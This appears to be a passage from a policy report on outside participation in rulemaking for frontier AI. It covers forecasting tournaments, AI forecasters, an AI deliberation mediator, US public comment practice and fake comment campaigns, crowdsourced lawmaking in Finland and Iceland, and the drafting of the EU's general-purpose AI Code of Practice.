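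The closest equivalent for a regulator is sorting the reports it receives after asking the public to look for hazards. A cheap panel could rank these by plausibility so that staff read the likeliest first. But general knowledge helps people judge a headline far more than it helps them judge whether a chatbot's laboratory instructions would work. The researchers also assigned the articles at random, so no organised group could flood the panel, as Allen and colleagues warn can happen where users choose what to flag. They recommend using panels alongside professional fact-checkers, whose verdicts were the standard for judging the laypeople.

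### Superforecasters and specialists on AI risk

Forecasts allow a fairer contest, because events eventually show who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups, specialists in fields relevant to human survival and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-range predictions. The organisers had them argue with each other in teams and offered money for accuracy, hoping that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce a shared estimate.

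AI specialists and superforecasters still disagreed after months of discussion, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, including four on AI. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

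| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the AI result alone is a weak reason for regulators to favor specialists. On green technology, the specialists did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. The specialists predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields. They may have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect progress in their own field, and AI progressed a lot.

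Members of the educated public did far worse than either group, scoring at the equivalent of the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. Laypeople can evidently rate headlines well as a panel even if they forecast poorly as individuals. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, so combining forecasts did help. But there was no evidence that the median was more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend, so a regulator that consults forecasters should also extrapolate the trend.

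Deciding what risk is acceptable depends partly on how likely a disaster is, and the tournament comes closest to addressing that question. However, nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to use it. The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their long-range views. A minister therefore can't use these track records to choose between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

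### The expert panel since 2025

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and often members of the public. In late 2025 the institute asked how well the best AI model would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

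One reader replied that 33% meant five problems out of fifteen, and that the four leading models had previously solved three between them, though only one each. That is a fair caution about a single small benchmark, but the panel made a similar mistake elsewhere. In spring 2026 it forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, while the survey was still open, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had therefore reached the public's forecast, and nearly the other two, more than seven months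 before the end of the year.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, gives two explanations for such errors. The first is that AI capabilities tend to advance together, so four years of low forecasts may amount to a single error, after which forecasters could return to their usual accuracy. The second is that the method that works best elsewhere, starting from the historical rate of change and adjusting it slightly, may suit AI poorly. Either way, forecasters share the error, so consulting more of them would do little to remove it.

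The panel's experts also disagree widely, which the median doesn't show. Differences between experts account for about half of the variation in their forecasts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The paper also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Those leaders have commercial reasons to talk up their products, but they also see models before anyone else does. Given the panel's record, its lower forecasts are weak evidence that the warnings are wrong.

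Asking several groups the same question also shows where specialists' views differ from the public's. In the spring survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 42% of the public. Part of this gap may come from different values, which expertise can't settle. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) divides respondents more finely, separating employees of AI companies from academic economists and policy researchers. A regulator worried about capture could use the same design to check whether industry employees answer differently from the other groups.

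Outsiders have also improved the panel's own work. One of its questions asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the probability of the scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report. One careful reader can similarly be enough to find a fault in a draft rule.

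### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently begun to compete with both crowds and specialists. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-4 could not clearly beat someone who answered 50% to every question in 2023, but that by 2024 a combination of twelve models had matched a crowd of 925 human forecasters over three months. *AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) described an AI system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AI forecasters, but trailed market prices on a harder set of questions. By July 2026 several systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan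 Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Metaculus, the forecasting website behind the cup, also runs a more careful comparison. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. If *p* is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened, the bots' score on a question is

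$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}\right)$$

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. They averaged −1.25 in spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and −0.26 that summer, or about 0.3% less probability. Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really ahead. However, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

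Adding more bots to the team did not improve its score. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 in the summer, far below the ten best. Weak raters had done little harm in the fact-checking experiment, probably because their errors differed enough to cancel out. Bots are less varied; in the spring, the ten best-placed bot makers who answered Metaculus' survey all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

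Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI systems match superforecasters on ForecastBench. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, from people working largely alone, and has since used statistical adjustment to compare those answers with newer AI systems' forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also says that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The Metaculus comparison avoids both problems because its professionals answer current questions and can discuss them.

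Good Judgment also objects that the AIs may be copying. On some ForecastBench questions, the AIs receive the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examined the benchmark's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, and found none that reliably beat the price it was given. A market price is itself a crowd's judgment, so some AI forecasters may rival crowds partly by using the crowds' answers. A regulator could not count on the same accuracy when asking about a new hazard that nobody has bet on.

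Regulators also need to know what would happen if they acted, such as whether recalling one model would push users towards a less safe one. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten adds that AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress.

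Within these limits, AI forecasters make an outside crowd less necessary for short-range questions with public evidence. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas an official can run an AI forecaster in the office. Mantic, a firm that builds AI forecasters, has already worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But an official who asks a system built on OpenAI's models about the risks of OpenAI's next model does not get a fully independent opinion.

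### An AI mediator for disagreements about values

Disagreements about values have no correct answer to score, so researchers measure other outcomes, such as whether people come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group, usually of five people, privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the winner of a simulated election. Members then rank several of these winning statements and criticise their favourite in writing, and the machine revises it.

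To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement that their group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional.

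The machine also increased agreement within groups, measured as the percentage on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group split four to one, for example, scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three large samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, so the drafting seems to have caused the increase. Human mediators may have the same effect, since opinions also converged in rounds where the human's statement won.

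In a further trial with 200 people representative of the British population, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. But convergence does not show that a group is right, and the trial did not include the expert hearings that a full citizens' assembly would have.

This experiment comes closest to deciding acceptable risk, and it also partly resembles drafting rules. In groups that were split at the start, 29% of members held the minority view, and the machine's first statements gave that view about the same weight. After members criticised the draft, the weight rose to 36%, and about two-thirds of participants preferred the revised version. Comments on a draft rule might help in the same way, but a rule has to specify exactly what a company must do, and a group can endorse a statement that lacks this precision.

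Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues agree that people who never meet may miss some of deliberation's benefits. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, so a government that used this machine to consult citizens about frontier AI would be relying on an AI developer's model to summarise public opinion of AI developers. The machine also does not check facts, and if a group starts with false beliefs about what AI models can do, the statement it agrees on may repeat them.

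## Open consultation and crowd-drafted law: the record

Governments asked the public to help make rules long before AI could mediate between citizens. The United States has an unusually full record of the results because its federal agencies must normally let anyone comment on a binding rule before adopting it. Other governments have gone further and invited the public to help write a law or a constitution.

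### How notice and comment works

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) outlines it.

1. The agency works out a proposal. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a working group drawn from the relevant offices does this, according to Gehrke and Paz (2024), in *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*.
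2. It publishes the proposal and explains what it intends to do.
3. Anyone may send comments, usually through the website regulations.gov.
4. The agency issues a final rule with a detailed legal and policy justification, which often runs to hundreds of pages.
5. Opponents can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency's reasoning contains a factual or logical error.

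Because of the last step, agencies have to answer the significant points that commenters raise. An agency that ignores a serious objection gives its opponents a reason to sue. But the Supreme Court held in 1978 that a comment must cross "a threshold requirement of materiality" before an agency's failure to consider it matters. Marcum and Paine, who used to read and answer public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive.

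Suppose an agency proposes that developers must report any model that scores above a threshold on a test of hacking skill. A million identical letters in favour would show only that many people want the rule, and the agency could answer them in a sentence. But if one engineer shows that developers can lower a model's score by rewording the test's instructions, the agency has to fix the test, explain why the problem doesn't matter, or risk losing in court.

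### Whose comments change rules

Businesses have had the most success in influencing rules through public comments. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. The rules drew only about 50 comments each on average, which suggests that few people outside the affected industries were following them.

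Lobbying also continues outside the comment process. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews important rules. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined more than 1,500 of these reviewed rules. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

Agencies change prominent rules in response to comments, though mostly on smaller matters. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy.

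The best evidence on form letters comes from a study by Balla, Beck and colleagues of 22 EPA rules from the Obama years. These rules attracted 1,049 mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation supplies a text and its supporters send it in. *Lost in the Flood?* compares these campaigns with a sample of 417 comments from companies and other organisations. It counts how often the EPA mentioned each campaign or comment in its published responses, and checks whether the final rule moved in the direction the commenters wanted.

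The EPA mentioned about 80% of organisations' comments and about 80% of campaigns at least once. But it mentioned the average organisation's comment 14 times and the average campaign three times. It mentioned one electricity company's comment on wastewater 154 times. The final rules matched 42% of the changes that organisations requested and 26% of those that campaigns requested, although this gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for all the other measured factors.

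Organisations may have done better because the EPA responded to detailed evidence or because it listened to industry, and Balla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily separate the two explanations. Regulated companies and industries wrote 81% of the organisations' comments, while environmentalists and others who wanted strict rules ran 68% of the campaigns. Either explanation would favour the developers of frontier AI, so an agency that wants useful comments from other people may have to give them data to work with.

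Mass comment campaigns occasionally appear to succeed on questions of value. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed letting internet providers sell faster access to websites that would pay for it, and changed course after receiving a large number of objections. In its final rule, the FCC said that the views of nearly 4 million commenters had informed the rule, but it did not respond to specific comments, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Mass comments can show an agency that the public cares about an issue, but the totals do not measure what the whole public thinks because people choose whether to comment.

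### Fake crowds

Comment totals are also easy to fake. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, and received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. According to Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021), an Associated Press report, a group funded by the broadband industry spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal. A 19-year-old in California sent more than 7.7 million against repeal, and unknown people sent another 1.6 million opposing it.

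The industry group had hired marketing companies, which copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed to join the campaign. One used information stolen in a data breach. Internal documents show the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud and concluded that they had not broken New York law.

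The fake comments on the two sides roughly offset each other, and the FCC had no legal reason to count them anyway. The greater harm was probably to real commenters, who wrote less than a fifth of the total.

Large dockets have since become more common. Marcum and Paine calculate that regulations.gov published about 279,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few controversial rules account for much of this.

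Until recently, anyone could also inflate the website's public comment count without writing extra comments. The comment form had a field for the number of people an attached file represented, and the website added whatever number the sender entered, up to 999,999, to the count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on a federal land-use docket, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on new rules for federal grants when the agency had posted about 165,000. A maintenance order for one Airbus model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. The government removed the field on 4 September 2026 but did not correct the old counts.

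### Comments written with AI

Language models make it easy to write thousands of distinct letters. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing them, while most items on its agenda draw only a handful. Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for campaigns. The consultant who hired CiviClick is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the local gas company. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*.

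It is uncertain how many of the 20,000 emails were false and how much they affected the vote. The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them, which is worrying, but five replies are far too few to support an estimate. CiviClick's chief executive says the campaign did not use AI to write the letters and suggests the three may have forgotten. Insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But the consultant says almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and one board member who voted against them objected to the cost for households.

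Ten residents of the San Francisco Bay Area similarly said that they had never sent the emails on clean air rules that bore their names, according to the *Los Angeles Times* opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026). The group behind those emails had used another platform that advertises AI. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the group received $150,000 from Chevron and claimed victory when officials recommended delaying the rules. Officials in Ohio have also received apparently fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

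Agencies have tried several defences. The EPA groups identical letters and posts one to stand for thousands, which saves reading time. Researchers can trace less exact copies with plagiarism-detection methods, as *Public Pressure* did for millions of comments. Both methods rely on shared wording, so a model that rewrites every letter can defeat them. Contacting the senders works better against stolen names, but most people in the Los Angeles sample never replied. Requiring proof of identity would stop more fakes but would also deter some real commenters, such as employees of an AI company who fear for their jobs.

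Others have turned to legislation or to AI. *DOCKET* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for AI-assisted comments, cites a Comment Integrity and Management Act that the House of Representatives passed in May 2024. The bill never became law. The paper also cites an analysis in which the office that runs the Head Start preschool programme used language models to process comments on its own draft rule. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked the public how agencies should process comments.

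An agency that weighs arguments instead of counting letters is well protected against a million rewritten form letters, but less so against AI-written comments that each raise a different technical objection, because its staff must read every one to find out which objections are sound. A company could use such comments to delay a rule or to build a case for court.

Officials could use AI to answer the comments too, but a model can miss an unusual point as easily as a tired official. According to reporting that Ascher discusses, the Department of Transportation plans to have Google's Gemini do 80% to 90% of the work of writing its rules, and its general counsel said "We want good enough." If AI writes both the objections and the replies, an agency could complete the whole procedure without learning anything from the public.

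### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. Because this was a request for information, the government had no duty to answer anyone. It received 10,068 submissions by the March deadline and published them in April. Most came from individuals, many of whom objected to AI companies training models on copyrighted work without permission. Companies, trade associations, universities and advocacy groups sent longer documents with specific proposals. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used a language model to extract the policy recommendations into a searchable database.

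The plan appeared on 23 July 2025 and matched several requests from developers. OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws, and the plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds. Anthropic had asked the government to test models for national security risks, and the plan assigned that work to CAISI (now CAISSI). Anthropic later said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. But the plan did not address copyright, although artists had written in about it and developers had asked for a right to train on artists' work.

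These matches do not show that the submissions changed anything. President Trump had ordered the plan in January with the stated aim of American dominance in AI, and developers had good reason to ask for measures that suited that aim. Showing influence would require comparing the final text with a draft from before the consultation, and the White House did not publish one. A regulator that wants people to trust its consultation could publish a draft first and then explain each change, as notice-and-comment rulemaking requires.

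### Peer-to-Patent

The most successful of these experiments, Peer-to-Patent, addressed the much narrower question of whether an invention is new. A patent office should grant a patent only for something new, so its examiners search for "prior art", earlier documents that already describe the invention. American examiners had perhaps 20 hours for each application, and much of the prior art in software was in old manuals, websites and program code that their databases did not cover. Beth Noveck, then a professor at New York Law School, proposed asking people who knew the field to help find it. She and the US Patent and Trademark Office launched Peer-to-Patent in June 2007.

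Companies such as IBM, Microsoft and General Electric volunteered patent applications, which the patent office examined sooner in return. The companies had to consent because the law at the time barred outsiders from arguing against a pending application without the applicant's permission. The website posted each application for several months. Anyone could register, discuss the claims, upload a document and explain which claim it affected. Participants then rated one another's documents, and the site sent the ten highest-rated to the examiner, who alone decided whether to grant the patent.

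More than 2,000 people registered in the first year. They submitted 173 pieces of prior art on 40 applications, so fewer than one in ten registrants can have submitted any. By the project's first annual report, examiners had issued initial decisions on 23 applications and had used the public's submissions in nine of them. About a fifth of participating examiners said the public had found material they could not have reached through the office's own databases.

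The sample is small, and companies may have volunteered their stronger applications. The pilot also did not measure whether the resulting patents held up better in court. Still, it produced a useful contribution in nine of 23 cases, a far higher rate than most open consultations achieve.

The narrow question explains much of this. Each participant had to find a document that was older than the application and described the same invention, and an examiner could check the date and the description by reading it. One person with an old manual was enough, and it didn't matter how many people disliked the patent. If the office had asked whether software should be patentable at all, it would have started a debate about values that no examiner had the authority to settle. The ten-document limit also kept the examiner's extra work small.

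The office ran a second pilot in 2010 and 2011. Congress then changed the law so that, from September 2012, anyone could send prior art on a pending application with a short explanation of its relevance. Public submissions therefore continued after the website closed, but without its public discussion and ratings.

An AI regulator could ask equally narrow questions. If a developer claims that its model refuses to explain how to make a certain poison, the regulator could ask the public for prompts that make it do so, and staff could verify each one in private. A broad question such as "How should we make AI safe?" would bring in far more text, with much less in it that anyone could check.

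### Finland's off-road traffic law

In 2013, Finland's Ministry of the Environment tried crowdsourcing on a whole law, the one governing snowmobiles and other off-road vehicles. Riders' interests conflict with those of landowners and of people who want quiet or worry about wildlife. The ministry worked with parliament's Committee for the Future and a team of researchers including Tanja Aitamurto and Hélène Landemore.

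Participants used a website to describe problems with the existing law and then propose solutions. They contributed about 500 ideas and 4,000 comments. Many described local conditions that officials in Helsinki might not have known about, the kind of dispersed knowledge Hayek had in mind. The researchers sorted the ideas, and a panel of experts and a group of participants evaluated them. Aitamurto and Landemore found that people with opposing interests argued constructively and learned from one another. But a later survey by Aitamurto and colleagues found that the participants were mainly educated men in full-time work, so they did not represent everyone the law affected.

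Civil servants remained responsible for turning the ideas into legal text. The reform then stalled inside the government, and no bill from the exercise reached parliament. The crowd had supplied information and options, but riders and landowners still wanted different things, and crowdsourcing could not make ministers choose between them.

### Iceland's draft constitution

Iceland gave its citizens a much larger part. After its banks collapsed in 2008, many Icelanders wanted a new constitution. In November 2010 a forum of about 950 people, chosen mostly by lot, spent a day discussing the values it should express. Voters then elected 25 people from 522 candidates to write it. The Supreme Court annulled that election over faults in how officials had run it, so parliament appointed almost the same people to a Constitutional Council.

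The council worked from April to July 2011 and posted successive drafts online. The public sent about 3,600 comments and several hundred formal proposals by email, on the council's website and through Facebook. The political scientist Alexander Hudson later compared the proposals with the drafts and found that nearly 10% of the proposals had led to a change in the text, most often in the section on rights. This is a respectable rate, but the council's 25 members, with expert advice, still wrote most of what journalists called the "crowdsourced constitution" and decided which suggestions to accept.

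The council approved its draft unanimously. In an advisory referendum in October 2012, with a turnout of about 49%, about two-thirds of those who answered the question wanted the draft to be the basis of a new constitution. Parliament nevertheless broke up for the April 2013 election without voting on the bill. The winning parties had been sceptical of the bill and did not take it up. Iceland's existing constitution requires two successive parliaments, with an election between them, to approve any amendment, so the draft needed support from politicians who had taken no part in writing it.

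The draft also had legal weaknesses. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in 2013 that many provisions were vague and that the proposed division of powers could lead to deadlock. Lawyers had already revised the text once for parliament, so these faults might have been fixable. Political opposition was harder to overcome, and more public comments would not have ended it.

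## The EU Code of Practice: a rule text drafted with nearly 1,000 participants

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing so far to a real test of whether outsiders can help write rules for frontier AI. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting, and the most demanding chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. The Code also started from a stronger position than Iceland's citizen-assisted constitution, which parliament was free to ignore, because a law already in force called for the Code and set a deadline.

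### Why the AI Act needed a code

The AI Act works like European product safety law. It sets out broad duties, and companies normally show they meet them by following harmonised standards, detailed technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Industry experts do most of the writing, with fewer people from civil society and trade unions. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why relying on these standards could not work for general-purpose models. Standards take years to write, but the duties for these models were due to apply on 2 August 2025, one year after the Act came into force. The few companies that built the most capable models also had no settled common practice for a standards body to write down.

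Article 56 of the Act therefore told the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" a code of practice covering two sets of duties. Article 53 sets documentation and copyright duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model falls into this class by default if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), about 33 models were above that threshold in July 2025, but the drafters expected the code's safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies at any time.

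The article gives outsiders very few rights. Under its full text, reprinted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the AI Office "may invite" providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, academics and other experts "may support the process". If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules without them.

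A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that signs, but must show by other means that it meets them. The Code is temporary, since formal standards should eventually replace it.

### How the drafting worked

According to CSIS, the AI Office first planned to work in private and opened the process only after public and political pressure. In July 2024 it called for participants and written views, and received almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, 21% came from industry, and only 4% represented companies that build general-purpose models.

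The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the text. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, who now sits on the AI Office's scientific panel. Each participant joined one or more of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance. Each group had about 300 members, who commented on the drafts but did not write them.

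The online meetings left little room for discussion. Ten preselected people, or about one member in thirty, could speak at each meeting. The others could answer polls and submit questions in advance, and usually the ten questions with the most votes were answered. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reports that participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Written comments were probably more useful. The first draft drew 354, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

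| Text | Published | Written comments due | Days to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | No further round | – |

Model providers had an extra way to contribute. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the official account of the process, calls them the Code's "main addressees" and says that the AI Office invited them to dedicated workshops with the chairs for each round. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. That November, CSIS predicted that the most important exchanges would happen in these workshops, because the providers would have to carry out the rules.

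The chairs missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 and published the final Code on 10 July, a little over eleven months after the call for participants. It has twelve commitments, ten of them on safety and security. The third draft had eighteen, sixteen of them on safety and security (LexisNexis, *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The drop is weak evidence of a change in strictness, since one commitment can cover as much as three.

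### What changed between the drafts

The longest argument over the safety chapter was about which risks companies must look for. In the second draft, the chairs divided the risks into two lists. Companies had to assess those on the first, which included nuclear risks, the loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination", and could choose whether to consider those on the second. EU governments had a say in approving the Code, and Google and Microsoft then sent them papers asking for discrimination to become optional. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained both papers and found that they made the request in identical words. The third draft made discrimination optional.

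Civil society groups objected at once. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and attributes the change to a narrow reading of the law. The third draft asked companies to consider an optional risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. A small, cheap model can discriminate as easily as a powerful one, so on this reading discrimination would rarely qualify. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) adds that the change would weaken outside testing, because evaluators would look only at the risks the company had picked.

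Not every critic wanted a longer list of systemic risks. Hugging Face, which runs the largest library of open models, complained in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the chairs had made two of the most problematic risk categories permanent while cutting transparency requirements.

Every signatory to the final Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list, as the companies had wanted. Their critics got part of what they sought, because signatories must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) now names threats to fundamental rights alongside the four mandatory risks.

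The rule on external evaluation also changed from draft to draft. The first draft proposed that independent experts help evaluate models with systemic risk before and after release, and asked participants who would qualify as a suitable evaluator. Some in the industry answered that the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, and wanted the Code to say that outside assessment was voluntary. The third draft gave them much of what they wanted. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, objected that a company could avoid outside assessment by pointing to its own expertise or to the assessment of a "similarly safe" model. The exemption for in-house expertise would have covered nearly every large developer, since they employ most of the people who know how to run such tests.

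In-house expertise no longer exempts a company from external evaluation in the final text. The exemption for similarly safe models remains, and companies that have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one are also exempt. Soder and Prović describe the result as a duty to conduct external evaluations "under specific circumstances". How often the duty applies will depend on how many qualified evaluators exist, and CSIS warned in 2024 that there were few.

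Participants had the least effect on the question of how much risk is too much. The first draft said that companies should sort risks into tiers of severity, with at least one tier that would be intolerable without safeguards, and asked participants how to define the tiers. CSIS thought this definition fundamental because frontier AI lacks the measurable, widely accepted limits that aviation and energy have. The final Code doesn't supply such limits. It sets out a procedure in which each company defines its own thresholds in advance, compares its model with them, and decides whether to proceed, add safeguards or stop. The AI Office can object later.

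Protection for whistleblowers weakened as the Code was drafted. The first draft called for companies to set up protections and a direct line to the AI Office. According to Soder and Prović, the final text only refers to the existing EU directive on whistleblowers, which probably does not protect employees outside the EU. Most frontier developers have their staff in the United States. The AI Office has since restored the direct line by opening its own confidential reporting tool for people who work with providers, but an American employer could still dismiss someone for using it.

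### Did the companies weaken it?

Corporate Europe Observatory describes a pattern of obligations in the second draft becoming encouragements in the third. The pattern is clearest in the copyright rules, which industry fought harder than anything in the safety chapter. A duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on other people's datasets became a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about those datasets.

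The identical wording in the Google and Microsoft papers is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. The chairs may have found the legal argument convincing on its own or may have heard it from governments. The drafts show what changed but not which comment caused it. American agencies must explain their responses to significant comments when they make rules, but Article 56 puts no similar duty on the chairs. A count of accepted and rejected proposals, like Hudson's for Iceland's constitution, would show more about participants' influence than a few striking cases can.

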